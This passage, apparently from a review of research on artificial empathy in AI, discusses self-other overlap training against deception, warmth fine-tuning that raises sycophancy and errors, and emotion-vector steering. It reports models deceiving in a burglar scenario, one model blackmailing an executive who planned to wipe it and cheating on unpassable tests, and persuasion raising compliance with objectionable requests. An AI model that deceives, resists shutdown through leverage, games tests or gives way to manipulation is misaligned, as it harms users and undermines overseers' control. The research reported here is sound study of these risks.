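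Whether coupling amounts to distress or to something closer to altruism depends on where the agent gets the number that represents its partner's condition. If the number is the partner's true condition, the agent can lower it only by improving that condition, so the partner's welfare is part of the goal itself. If the number is the agent's own estimate, as it always is outside a simulation, the agent can also lower it by looking away or by changing how the partner looks. A care robot that estimates its patients' distress from their faces could lower the number as much by sedating them as by treating the cause of their pain.

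Engineers could block some of these escapes, for example by making the agent assume the worst about the welfare of anyone it can't see, but they would have to think of each one in advance. Sober and Wilson saw the same weakness in parents who help only to relieve a bad feeling.

### Treating "you" and "Bob" alike

The other method that researchers have worked out in detail changes how a language model represents people. Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) based it on the idea that people are less inclined to deceive others if they represent them much as they represent themselves. In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, they tried to make a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes while producing an answer, more similar between text about itself and text about someone else.

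They wrote pairs of prompts that differ only in whom they refer to. One says that *you* intend to steal an item and asks which room you would recommend to *yourself*. Its partner says the same about someone called Bob. The researchers ran both prompts through the model and compared the activations at one layer, using the mean squared error:

loss = average of (self activation − other activation)²

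If two activations are 0.2 and 0.9 for "you", and 0.6 and 0.1 for Bob, the differences are 0.4 and 0.8. Their squares are 0.16 and 0.64, and the loss is the average of the squares, 0.40. Training adjusts the model to reduce this loss. The prompts stop before any answer, so nobody shows the model an honest reply or rewards it for one.

In the main test, the model is in a house with a burglar called Bob. One room contains something cheap, such as a plastic fork, and another something expensive, such as an espresso machine. The model and Bob both want to steal the expensive item, only the model knows where it is, and Bob asks. The researchers count sending him to the cheap item as deception. They also tried two different stories, a treasure hunt and an escape room, in which the untrained models deceived Bob at least 98.8% of the time. The table gives the share of deceptive answers:

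| Model | Burglar, before training | Burglar, told to be honest | Burglar, after training | Treasure hunt, after training | Escape room, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral (7 billion parameters) | 73.6% | 73.2% | 17.3% | 99.7% | 59.2% |
| Gemma 2 (27 billion) | 100% | 100% | 9.4% | 0% | 6.6% |
| CalmeRys (78 billion) | 100% | 100% | 2.7% | 0% | 0.5% |

The training had little effect on general ability. On MT-Bench, a test of how well models answer a range of questions, the two larger models' scores fell by less than half a point from nearly 9, and Mistral's score hardly changed.

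The drop in the burglar test is large, which is striking for training without answers. Mistral's treasure hunt result shows that the effect doesn't always carry over to a new story. In an earlier workshop version of the paper, Carauleanu and colleagues trained Mistral on its outputs instead of its internal activations, and got the opposite pattern. Deception fell from 98.4% to 57.8% in the treasure hunt, but only from 100% to 94.6% in the escape room. So what this small model learns seems to depend on the details of the training. The larger models did much better on both stories, but both resemble the training prompts, in which Bob also wants something valuable and the model has to choose a room to recommend.

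### Honesty, or a habit of naming the valuable room?

The models may have learned something simpler than honesty, which is to give Bob the answer they would give themselves. For a model whose goal is to get the espresso machine, that answer is the room that contains it. Bob wants the espresso machine too, so the answer looks honest. Researchers could distinguish this habit from honesty by having Bob ask where the plastic fork is.

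Carauleanu and colleagues checked that the models could still tell themselves apart from Bob. The model has seen a valuable object in one room, Bob has seen one in another, and a game show host asks where Bob thinks the object is. The two smaller models answered correctly every time and the largest 95% of the time. This is good evidence that training did not completely merge the two characters. But both rooms contained something valuable, so the test can't rule out the habit.

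One of Mistral's answers after training also suggests that it had not become deeply honest. It pointed Bob to the espresso machine and then said that the plastic fork was a decoy to mislead others. Mistral was also inconsistent before training. In one rewording of the burglar story, it chose the "deceptive" room 40.4% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance, so some of its original deception may have been guesswork.

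It is also unclear how much of the result was due to overlap. Gemma's deception fell by about 90 points, but the researchers' usual measure of overlap did not change. They found an increase only when they measured a different set of layers, which was a reasonable place to look because they had trained on the output of an attention layer. They compared their method with an instruction to be honest, but not with ordinary training on honest answers or with training that matched unrelated pairs of prompts. Without those comparisons, nobody can tell whether matching "you" with "Bob" is what reduced the deception.

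Carauleanu and colleagues also tried the method on simple agents that learn by trial and error. A blue agent knows which of two landmarks is the real goal, and a red agent that doesn't know follows the blue one. The researchers first rewarded the blue agent for luring the red agent to the fake landmark, and it learned to do so. They then trained the blue agent to have similar activations whether or not the red agent was nearby, while keeping its movements close to what they had been. Afterwards it behaved much more like an agent that had never had a reason to deceive.

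This result is good for honesty but strange for empathy. An agent that responds the same way whether or not anyone is there can't lure a person into a trap, but it also can't notice that the person needs help. Nobody would say David empathized with Maria if his mind worked exactly the same way whether or not she was in the room.

Carauleanu and colleagues don't claim that their findings extend to every kind of deception or to systems in real use. They leave harder tests to future work, including tests on "sleeper agents", models that hide their intentions for a long time. In some more recent work, researchers try other approaches to artificial empathy. Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan (2026), in *Artificial Empathy*, call self-other overlap "primarily intuition-driven" and object that it requires researchers to identify correctly which activations represent the self and which represent others.

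Kuhn and colleagues' own system uses what it has learned about acting in the world to work out which things around it are agents and what they are trying to do. They tested it on a 15-by-15 grid. The system started from an agent that had learned to collect food, then watched a different agent head for an edge of the grid while a decoy wandered at random. It learned to imitate the agent heading for the edge, and after 35 rounds it did nearly as well. The researchers hope a later version will combine other agents' aims with its own, but so far the system has only learned to recognise them. Recognising others' aims is cognitive empathy, which did not lead Yoshida and Man's agents to share.

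Wyrick looked for overlap that develops without a loss function designed to produce it. In his cooperative game, Frog and Toad, some small networks developed units that responded both to their own distress and to their partner's, much as a monkey's mirror neurons respond both when it performs an action and when it watches one. He reports that these shared patterns supported cooperation. He acknowledges that affective empathy can lead people to relieve their own discomfort instead of helping, so finding such patterns in a larger model would not show that it was safe.

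### Why overlap is not concern

Carauleanu and colleagues defend their method with brain research, including the scans of kidney donors. But those studies compared brain activity when people felt pain and when they watched someone else feel it, while the training matches a model's internal activity on two sentences about theft. The studies also don't show that overlap made anyone generous.

The training is closer to the merging of self and other that Cialdini proposed as a rival to altruism. The difference matters even to an engineer who wants good behaviour whatever the motive, because merging and concern lead to different behaviour when two people want different things. If David was crying at work, he might want the whole team to come over and cheer him up, but his colleague Maria hates crying in front of people. When she cries at work, he will call everyone over if he treats her as he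 would want to be treated, but find her an empty room if he is concerned for her. Yoshida and Man's coupling has an advantage here, because the reward depends on the partner's condition and not on what the possessor would want in the partner's place.

Honesty and concern for others can also conflict, as in Lupoli's experiments on kind lies. A model that became more empathic in the human sense might deceive people more often, at least when the truth would hurt them. So a fall in deception is a poor measure of empathy, though it is welcome for other reasons.

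The burglar test is an especially strange way to measure empathy, because the honest answer helps a thief. The person who needs concern is the owner of the espresso machine, whom the story never mentions. Someone who felt for the owner would refuse to point out either room, but Gemma and CalmeRys could hardly do that, since they were told to reply with only the name of a room.

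## What happens when language models are trained to be warm

Companies already sell chatbots that sound caring. They can make one by training a model on warmer answers, without using self-other overlap or building a machine with something to lose. OpenAI trains its models to be "empathetic", and Anthropic wants its models to have a warm relationship with users. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) tested whether training a model to be warm makes its answers less accurate.

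They define warmth as the degree to which a model's output leads people to infer good intentions. A con man can be warm in this sense, and so can a model that has no intentions.

### The same answers in a warmer style

Ibrahim and colleagues started with 3,667 ChatGPT replies from 1,617 real conversations with people. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rewrite each reply to sound warmer without changing its meaning or facts. The new versions expressed empathy and used informal wording, validating language and words like "we". The researchers then fine-tuned five models on these replies: GPT-4o itself, two sizes of Meta's Llama, Mistral-Small and Qwen-32b.

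To check that the models had become warmer, researchers measured how much more likely a text is to follow phrases like "My friend said" than phrases like "The stranger said". Human raters also found the new versions warmer.

Each model and its warm version then answered the same questions, 500 each on general knowledge, common misconceptions and medicine, and 125 on conspiracy theories and other disinformation. In some versions of a question, the user also mentioned something personal, such as being sad, or suggested a wrong answer. GPT-4o marked the replies, and people checked a sample of its marks.

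The original models got between 4% and 35% of the answers wrong, depending on the test. The warm versions did worse on all four tests, by 8.6 percentage points on medicine, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on general knowledge. The gap also depended on what the user added to the question:

| What the user added | Extra errors by the warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
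| Admiration for the model, or deference to it | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Users' anger, happiness and closeness to the model made no reliable difference. The warm models therefore fell furthest behind the originals in situations where a tactful person might also hesitate to correct someone.

The abstract and the University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* both give a larger increase, of 10 to 30 points. The averages are mostly below 10, so the larger figures presumably come from the worst combinations of model and question. In one of Oxford's examples, an original model was asked whether Hitler escaped to Argentina in 1945 and answered that he had killed himself in Berlin. The warm version began "Let's dive into this intriguing piece of history together" and went on to claim that declassified American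 documents supported the escape. In another example, from the Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), a warm model suggested that coughing can bring relief during a heart attack.

### Was warmth the cause?

Fine-tuning can damage a model regardless of the style of the training material, so Ibrahim and colleagues gave the models standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. The warm versions did about as well as the originals, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. Their answers were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average gap only from 7.4 points to 7.0.

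In the most useful check, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, direct and emotionally neutral. Their error rates ranged from 3 percentage points above the originals' to 13 points below. The cold models made fewer errors than the warm models throughout, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of the conditions. The preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), tested only two cold models and reported a significant difference in around 90% of conditions. The researchers also tried instructing models to be warm without training them, which produced a weaker and less consistent version of the effect of warmth training.

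The results from the cold models make it unlikely that fine-tuning itself caused the errors, but they don't show which part of the warm style did. The warm replies contained validating language, and a model that learns to validate people's feelings may start validating their beliefs too. GPT-4o may also have softened some corrections while rewriting them, despite its instructions. The researchers compared only 50 rewritten messages with the originals.

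It's also hard to know how much of this happens in commercial chatbots. All five models date from 2024, and companies may train theirs more carefully. Perhaps few users mention a sad day and a false belief while asking a factual question. On the other hand, the researchers trained their models on ordinary conversations, and a companion app might train on much more intimate ones.

### Sounding caring and caring

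The training changed how the models write, but it gave them no reason to want users to be better off. The results are therefore about expressed empathy, and they don't show whether real concern for users would also make a model less accurate.

Suppose Maria has chest pains and tells David she has read that coughing will help. David may avoid contradicting her if he mainly wants her to like him. But if he wants her to live, he will call an ambulance and tell her she is wrong, because concern for her gives him a reason to be honest that a friendly manner doesn't.

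But Lupoli's experiments on kind lies suggest that concern doesn't guarantee honesty. Those lies were about an essay, and the harm to the writer was small and easy to overlook. Sibicky's concerned participants helped less when their help could do long-term harm. I'd guess that a model with something like concern would still flatter people about their poems but would correct their mistakes about heart health, though none of these studies tested such a model.

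A more practical experiment, suggested by Ibrahim and colleagues, would train models on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists. If models trained this way made no extra errors, validation would be the likely cause of the problem. If they still made extra errors, it would be harder to blame a badly chosen set of examples. Ibrahim and colleagues also suggest rewarding models for warmth and accuracy together, though they don't know whether either method would preserve both.

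### Turning up "loving" inside a model

Researchers can also change a model's internal activity directly, without training it on new replies. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, did this at Anthropic with the company's own model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write stories in which a character feels a particular emotion, 1,200 for each of 171 emotions, and recorded its activations as it processed them. For each emotion they then calculated a vector, a list of numbers that represents a direction in the model's activity:

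emotion vector = average activation for that emotion − average activation across all the emotions

They also removed patterns that were common in emotionally neutral text. *Steering* means adding the vector to the model's activations while the model writes. A strength of 0.1 means the added vector is a tenth as long as a typical activation, and a negative strength means subtracting the vector.

Steering the model towards "loving", "happy" or "calm" made it more sycophantic, while steering it away from them made it less sycophantic but harsher. In one example, a user claimed to have painted a flood six months before it happened and was now scared to paint disasters. Without steering, the model politely explained coincidence and suggested sealing a dated painting with a witness. Steered towards "loving" (0.1), it told the user never to fear the gift. Steered away from "loving" (−0.1), it rejected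 the claim more bluntly. Steered away from "calm" (−0.1), it swore and told the user to see a psychiatrist immediately.

The steering experiment is better causal evidence than the fine-tuning study in one respect, because the researchers changed a single direction in the model without showing it any validating replies. But the "loving" vector also makes words like "treasure" and "loved" more likely, so steering may make the model write like a devoted character, and such characters seldom ask for evidence. In that case, the effect would be another change of style. The evidence also comes from only one model.

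The same experiments give a reason not to remove these vectors. In one test, set in a fictional company, the model learned that an executive planned to wipe it and was having an affair. The model blackmailed him in 66% of runs when the researchers steered it away from "calm", in 72% when they steered it towards "desperate", and in none when they steered it towards "calm". On programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass, the model cheated about 65% of the time when they suppressed "calm" and about 10% when they strengthened it. An engineer who reduced "calm" to stop a model flattering people might also make it more likely to blackmail and cheat.

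High activity in a model's "loving" vector doesn't always go with flattery. One user wrote that they had stopped talking to most people because only the AI really listened, and asked it not to object. The "loving" and "empathetic" vectors were highly active both in an early version of the model and in the version Anthropic had trained further as an assistant. Yet the later version was more direct and called the user's isolation a warning sign. This is only one conversation, but it suggests that a model can be warm and still disagree.

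Sofroniew and colleagues call these patterns "functional emotions" and stress that they don't imply any feeling. The vectors also respond to the emotions of users and fictional characters, so they aren't specific to the assistant. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) questions even this more modest label, because the vectors change the model's output without reorganising its attention, decision speed and motivation as emotions do in animals. Whether the label is right makes little practical difference to a user with a false belief, but it matters more to anyone who hopes that a "loving" vector amounts to concern.

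### Taking the user's side

People also ask chatbots about quarrels, where mistakes are harder to count than false facts. David might ask whether he was wrong in an argument with Maria, and the chatbot would have only his account. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied how models answer such questions and how the answers affect the people who ask.

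One study compared 11 models with human judgments on requests for advice, accounts of conflicts and descriptions of harmful acts. The models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The figure seems to be in percentage points, because the human rate was zero for one set, which consisted of 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong. The models sided with those writers 51% of the time.

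In the most realistic of the three experiments, 800 Americans discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either affirmed what they had done or disapproved of it. Those who were affirmed rated themselves 25% more "in the right" and were 10% less willing to apologise, make the first move or change their behaviour. The effects were larger when participants imagined being in somebody else's quarrel. When participants wrote to the other person, 50% apologised or admitted fault after a sycophantic answer, compared with 75% after a critical one.

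Cheng and colleagues had no neutral group, so part of the difference may come from disapproving answers making people more apologetic than usual. They left one out because people tended to read neutral answers as approval. Participants also reported what they intended to do, and nobody checked whether they apologised in real life.

One of the experiments also varied the tone of the answer, from warm and human-like to neutral and machine-like. Tone made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make peace. A company therefore can't solve the problem by giving a flattering chatbot a colder tone. Warmth training looks dangerous mainly because it changes what a model tells people, and a warm answer that told David to apologise might do no harm.

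The sycophantic answers were less likely to mention the other person's point of view. This resembles the favouritism towards Sheri Summers in Batson's waiting-list experiment, with the user in Sheri's position and Maria as one of the other children. A model can show this favouritism without feeling anything, just by learning that users like being agreed with. Cheng's participants rated the sycophantic answers higher and were 13% more likely to want to return to the chatbot.

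### Could an empathic AI be fairer than people?

Bloom has defended chatbots that express empathy. In 2024 he wrote *In praise of empathic AI* with the psychologists Michael Inzlicht and Daryl Cameron and the philosopher Jason D'Cruz. They set aside whether a machine can have empathy and ask whether its expressions of empathy help the people who receive them. They argue that people benefit from feeling heard, and that a chatbot can offer this to anyone without getting tired. People also confide more readily in a machine because they worry less about being judged, and they seem to feel as good afterwards as they do after confiding in a person.

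This is consistent with Bloom's earlier view, because a chatbot can comfort someone without using shared feelings to decide what is right. But this defence of warm chatbots holds only if the comforting words don't affect the rest of the answer. In Ibrahim's experiments, the models that sounded more caring also gave worse medical answers.

Inzlicht and colleagues also hoped that AI would avoid empathy's partiality. They gave ChatGPT prompts based on classic psychology experiments, and found that it expressed empathy equally for different groups and didn't neglect strangers. When it had a chance to favour someone it had expressed empathy for, it declined and cited fairness.

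These checks were informal, and the chatbot is now several years old. They mainly show that ChatGPT can *describe* a fair choice, and as with Batson's supervisors, knowing the principle is weak evidence of following it. A stronger test would have a model fill a waiting list from hundreds of pairs of files that differ only in the patient's nationality or in how moving the write-up is. Researchers could test for favouritism towards other AI systems in the same way, by having a model divide computing time between a person's project and an identical one belonging to another AI.

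Cheng's results suggest that a model could treat every nationality alike and still be partial to whoever is talking to it. Ibrahim's results point to another kind of unequal treatment, since a warm model's accuracy fell more when users were sad than when they were happy. None of these users was trying to manipulate the model with a sad story.

Inzlicht and colleagues foresaw some of this. They warned that unconditional empathy could encourage selfish or harmful behaviour, such as exploiting a partner, and that people might become disappointed by their friends' limited patience. They also worried that people would rely on AI to empathise for them and get worse at empathising themselves. They still thought AI's potential to relieve suffering was worth investigating, as long as users know they are talking to a machine.

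### People rate AI empathy highly but often choose a person

There is good evidence that people like what these systems write. Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, had 556 people evaluate AI and human replies to descriptions of personal experiences. The participants rated the AI's replies as more compassionate than those of selected human writers, including trained crisis responders. This held even when they knew who had written each reply, though they were judging replies to other people.

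In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026), participants imagined situations such as a rejected marriage proposal, or described something painful from their own lives. They chose whether to get a reply from a person or from ChatGPT, then rated the reply they received. According to *The AI empathy paradox*, they chose a person 57% to 62% of the time across the four studies. Yet they found the AI's replies more empathetic and felt more heard when they received one.

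The article calls this a wide margin, but around two in five choices went to the AI. For those who chose a person, the source of the reply must have mattered as well as its quality. One explanation is that people value the effort behind a reply. If David writes to Maria when he is tired, she learns that she matters to him, whereas a chatbot can produce the same letter without sacrificing anything. The ratings complicate this explanation because participants thought that the AI had put *more* effort into its replies, as Wenger explains in Penn State's *Q&A* (2026), though they may have been answering as if it were human.

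People may also doubt that a machine can care. In experiments described by Harvard, participants valued messages that showed understanding about equally whether they thought a person or an AI had written them. They found messages that expressed shared feeling or care more empathic when they believed a person had written them. Many were willing to wait for a human reply. This fits the distinction between cognitive empathy, which people seem to accept from a machine, and the kinds of empathy that require feeling.

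High ratings don't show that a reply was good for the person who received it. Cheng's participants preferred the answers that made them less willing to apologise, so some of the AI's advantage in other studies could come from agreeing with people. Researchers could check this by having independent judges mark each reply for unwarranted agreement, then comparing only replies with similar marks.

Wenger's studies let participants choose directly between a person and an AI, but he points out that people don't always have that choice. A chatbot may be most valuable when nobody else is available. If Maria can't sleep the night after losing her job and David isn't answering his phone, a warm reply could help her through the night. But she will also be sad and may have false beliefs about her prospects, and those are the conditions in which Ibrahim's warm models made the most additional mistakes.

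## Do emotional appeals move AI systems?

When a user tells a chatbot that she is frightened, the chatbot has only her words to go on, and a fraudster can type the same words. A system that responds to distress may therefore respond to anyone who expresses it, sincerely or not. An emotional message could make a model's answers better or worse, lead it to favour one person over others, or get it to do something it should decline. Researchers have tested all of these effects, and the results differ a good deal.

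### Emotional wording and correct answers

*Large Language Models Understand and Can be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli* (2023) reported that models did better on tests when the question came with a phrase such as "This is very important to my career", with a headline gain of 115%. *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* (2024) attributed this figure to a focus on whichever phrase had worked best. The original gain averaged 2.58% across all eleven phrases, and the 2024 paper's repeat of the tests found a gain of 1%, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

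Results from more recent tests are consistent with the replication. In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) put a short emotional sentence, such as "I feel like crying over this mess", before questions from six standard tests. Accuracy hardly changed. On school mathematics, a DeepSeek model got 94.97% of the questions right without the extra sentence and between 94.62% and 95.42% with it, depending on the emotion. Rewording the question lowered the score more, in one case to 88.36%. Stronger emotional language made little further difference on medical questions. Results varied more on questions about social situations, but no emotion helped consistently.

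Zhao and colleagues also trained a small program to choose the emotion that suited each question, and this worked better than using one emotion throughout. They take this as a sign that emotional wording carries some useful signal. But they didn't test whether the program would have done as well choosing from six neutral sentences.

Exam questions have fixed answers, so an emotional appeal has little room to work. Ibrahim's warm models made more mistakes when users were sad. Accuracy tests can also miss flattery. Patel and Liang (2026), in *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity*, found that positive emotional wording made answers more accurate but also more sycophantic. This is weak evidence from a student project, and Zhao, who tested more thoroughly, found no reliable gain in accuracy.

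### Rokia again, with models as the donors

Emotional appeals can have more influence when a model decides who gets help. Raiyan (2026), in *Narrative over Numbers*, adapted the Rokia experiment for 16 language models. Each had an imaginary $5 and read about either one named child or hunger statistics. Over 3,726 trials, the models gave an average of $4.06 after reading about the child and $3.79 after reading the statistics, a difference of 0.22 standard deviations. This is about twice the effect that Lee and Feeley's meta-analysis found in people, and Maier's replication found no effect in people.

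The average conceals very large differences between models:

| Model | Named child | Statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | $4.36 | $3.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $5.00 | $4.13 |
| Grok 4 | $4.29 | $3.89 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $2.95 | $3.00 |
| GPT-5.2 | $3.27 | $3.95 |

So whether an AI shows the identifiable victim effect depends on the model. A charity that used Kimi K2.5 to sort applications would favour those with a good story, while one that used GPT-5.2 might penalise them.

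The models may also have recognised the experiment. Some of the material used Rokia's name, and when Raiyan asked the models about the effect, they defined it correctly about 94% of the time. A model trained on many descriptions of a famous study could reproduce the published result even if a new sad story would not affect its answers. A better test would use unfamiliar cases and, if possible, real applications for money.

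The models did not give more when there were more victims. They gave $3.29 on average when there was one victim and $2.38 when there were three million. With full descriptions, a group of eight got the same as one person, to within a cent. When the models had to divide the $5 between Rokia and a fund for many victims, they gave Rokia $2.47 and the fund $1.28, and kept the rest. People who compare the two usually favour the larger group.

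Pictures may make AI models less sensitive to the number of lives at stake. In *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026), most models became more willing to act as the number of lives saved rose when they read a dilemma as text. Many responded much less to the numbers when they saw the dilemma as an image, though some may have miscounted the people in the picture.

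Asking a model to think harder doesn't necessarily help. When Raiyan told models to reason step by step, the gap between donations to the child and donations to statistical victims grew from 17 cents to 42. Telling them to reason about lives saved per dollar removed the gap by raising donations to the statistical victims from $2.83 to $3.23, without reducing the child's. This was a better result than that of the lesson in the original Rokia study. When the models were given a similar lesson, donations to the statistical victims fell by 18 cents and the child's didn't change.

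### Who deserves help?

*FairFund-Bench* (2026) tested 14 models and found that the explanation given for a person's need affected how much money they received several times more than the largest difference between demographic groups did. This held whether the models rated one claimant or divided money among several. The benchmark measures judgements about who deserves help, which people also make, rather than reactions to distress. But a claimant who knows which explanation brings the most money can give it even if it is false.

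*Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) found that models also rate a person's moral character more highly when that person has suffered a minor wrong. The increase ranged from 0.5 to 1.9 points on a nine-point scale, depending on the model, and the smallest was close to the increase seen in human ratings. If a model were helping to settle a dispute, each side might gain by presenting itself as the victim.

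### Patients who sound dramatic

In medicine, emotional language can get people less help. Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, altered the style of patients' messages while trying to keep the medical facts the same. They asked four models, including GPT-4, whether the patient could manage at home. "Colourful" messages, with exclamations and words like "really" and "very", changed the advice 12.9% of the time, more than any other alteration. They also increased the rate at which models wrongly recommended home care, by 5.9 percentage points.

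Some of this has nothing to do with emotion, since adding blank spaces alone changed the advice 6.4% of the time. A small language model also wrote the colourful versions and may have changed their meaning. But the direction of the errors is worrying. Gourabathina points out in MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* that failing to send someone to a doctor is much more harmful than sending someone who didn't need to go.

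People seem less easily distracted by the style of a message than AI models are. In *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025), 36 medical students and four models responded to the same kinds of message, and changes of style affected the students' decisions less. But the models were more cautious overall, and recommended home care far less often than the students did. All four models were old by 2026, and newer ones may do better.

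### Getting a model to agree

The most serious worry is that an emotional appeal could get a model to do something it should refuse. The best evidence is about persuasion in general. Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) found in *Call Me A Jerk* that using well-known principles of persuasion raised an older model's compliance with objectionable requests from about 33% to 72%.

*Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (2026), a larger follow-up by the same team, tested three newer models from different companies. Across 126,000 conversations, persuasion raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%. The researchers compared each persuasive message with a similar one that left the persuasion out, so the increase is probably not due to the messages' length or subject. All three models reasoned before they answered, and sometimes identified the attempt to influence them,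 but compliance still rose.

These rates don't show how often models agree to harmful requests in ordinary use, because Meincke and colleagues chose requests that the models sometimes refused and sometimes accepted. None of the seven principles was an appeal to pity. The study shows that social pressure works on models, and distress is one kind of social pressure, but it may not work equally well. A direct test would compare how models respond to the same forbidden request from a calm user and a desperate one.

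### Why no feeling is needed

David sends money because he is worried about Maria. Meincke and colleagues give two reasons why persuasion in general works on AI models, and these could also explain why a model would send the money without any worry.

Language models learn from human writing, including letters, novels and online forums, where people who say they are desperate tend to get reassurance and often an exception to the rules. A model trained on such texts will tend to respond in the same way. Companies then train the model further on people's ratings of its answers, and people like polite, cooperative answers. Raters who dislike seeing a model refuse an upset user will unintentionally train it to give way.

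Imitation of human writing may be enough to produce most of the bias, though Raiyan thinks that much of it comes from later training to follow instructions. He compared two versions of Meta's LLaMA 3 70B, one trained only to continue text and one trained further to follow instructions. Describing a single child raised donations by $0.86 in the first and $0.99 in the second. In standard deviations, the effects were much further apart, at 0.47 and 1.38, mainly because the second version's answers varied less. The second version also gave the child the full $5 every time, so the limit may have hidden part of the effect in dollars.

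If so, a company would have to train its model on examples in which someone is kind to a distressed person and still says no. It couldn't avoid the problem by building a model without emotions, or by showing that the model has none.

### What Anthropic says it wants

*Claude's constitution*, which describes how Anthropic's Claude models should behave, explains how the company hopes to combine warmth with resistance to manipulation. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* that the January 2026 version moved away from a simple list of rules. Anthropic generally prefers good values and judgement to strict rules, and by good values it means "genuine care and ethical motivation" together with practical wisdom.

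It makes exceptions where mistakes would be very costly, where a model's judgement may not be reliable enough, and where a lack of firm commitments "would create exploitable incentives for manipulation". The last exception matters most here. If a sufficiently sad story could get a model to reveal a stranger's address, people would have a reason to invent sad stories. A firm rule against revealing it removes that reason, but also means refusing the rare person whose story is true and who has a good reason to ask.

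This division is sensible, but it is an aim. Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic released before this constitution, was one of the three models that became more compliant under persuasion. Claude Opus 4.6 barely distinguished between the named child and the statistics, though Raiyan's experiment can't show whether Anthropic's guidance was the reason.

### Helping Maria without paying a fraudster

Suppose Maria's old employer uses an AI system to answer staff and make payments. At half past four, someone claiming to be Maria writes from a new address. The sender repeats the story that fooled David, about the lost phone and the landlord, and asks for Maria's last £600 of pay to go into a different bank account today. If the message is really from Maria and the system ignores her distress, her request may sit in a queue until Monday, and she could lose her home. But if the system pays out because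 a message is sad, anyone who can write one can take her money. The damage could also spread further than it would with David, who would warn his colleagues after one fraud, because a message that works on one copy of a model may work on every copy.

One option is to let distress change the system's tone and attention, but not what it believes or is allowed to do. The system could answer kindly, move the message to the front of the queue and ask whether Maria has somewhere to sleep, without changing its view of who she is or where the money may go. Zhao's results suggest this is possible, since emotional wording hardly affected what models said was true. Ibrahim's results suggest a company could lose this separation by training its model to be warm.

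Distress is sometimes evidence. If a caller with chest pain sounded terrified, a nurse on a telephone line would rightly take note and ask more questions. A model can do the same, with little harm done if the terror is fake. The facts behind someone's distress can also give them a right to something. An airline that refunds bereaved passengers should consider whether there was a death, and a passenger who writes calmly has as strong a claim as one in tears.

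That leaves the question of when to check. A simple rule is to check before acting if

p × L > c

where p is the chance that the story is false, L is the loss if the system acts on a false story, and c is the cost of checking, including any harm from the delay. If one such message in ten is false, paying £600 without a check loses £60 on average, so a phone call that costs £5 is worth making. For a £20 refund the average loss is only £2, and it is better to pay and accept some fraud. With chest pain, c is enormous and a needless ambulance costs much less, so the system should tell the caller to ring for one immediately.

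A weakness of the rule is that p depends on the policy. A company that pays small claims without question will soon get more false ones, and software can send thousands of them. The company would have to keep measuring p and lower the limit for unchecked payments when fraud rises.

It is safer not to let the model decide whether to release large payments. Ordinary software can hold the £600 until someone confirms the new account through contact details the company already had, so that no message to the model can release it. That check wouldn't work if Maria really had lost her phone, so the company needs another way to confirm the account, such as having her come to the office with identification. The system should tell her about this option in its first reply, while she still has time to get there before five.
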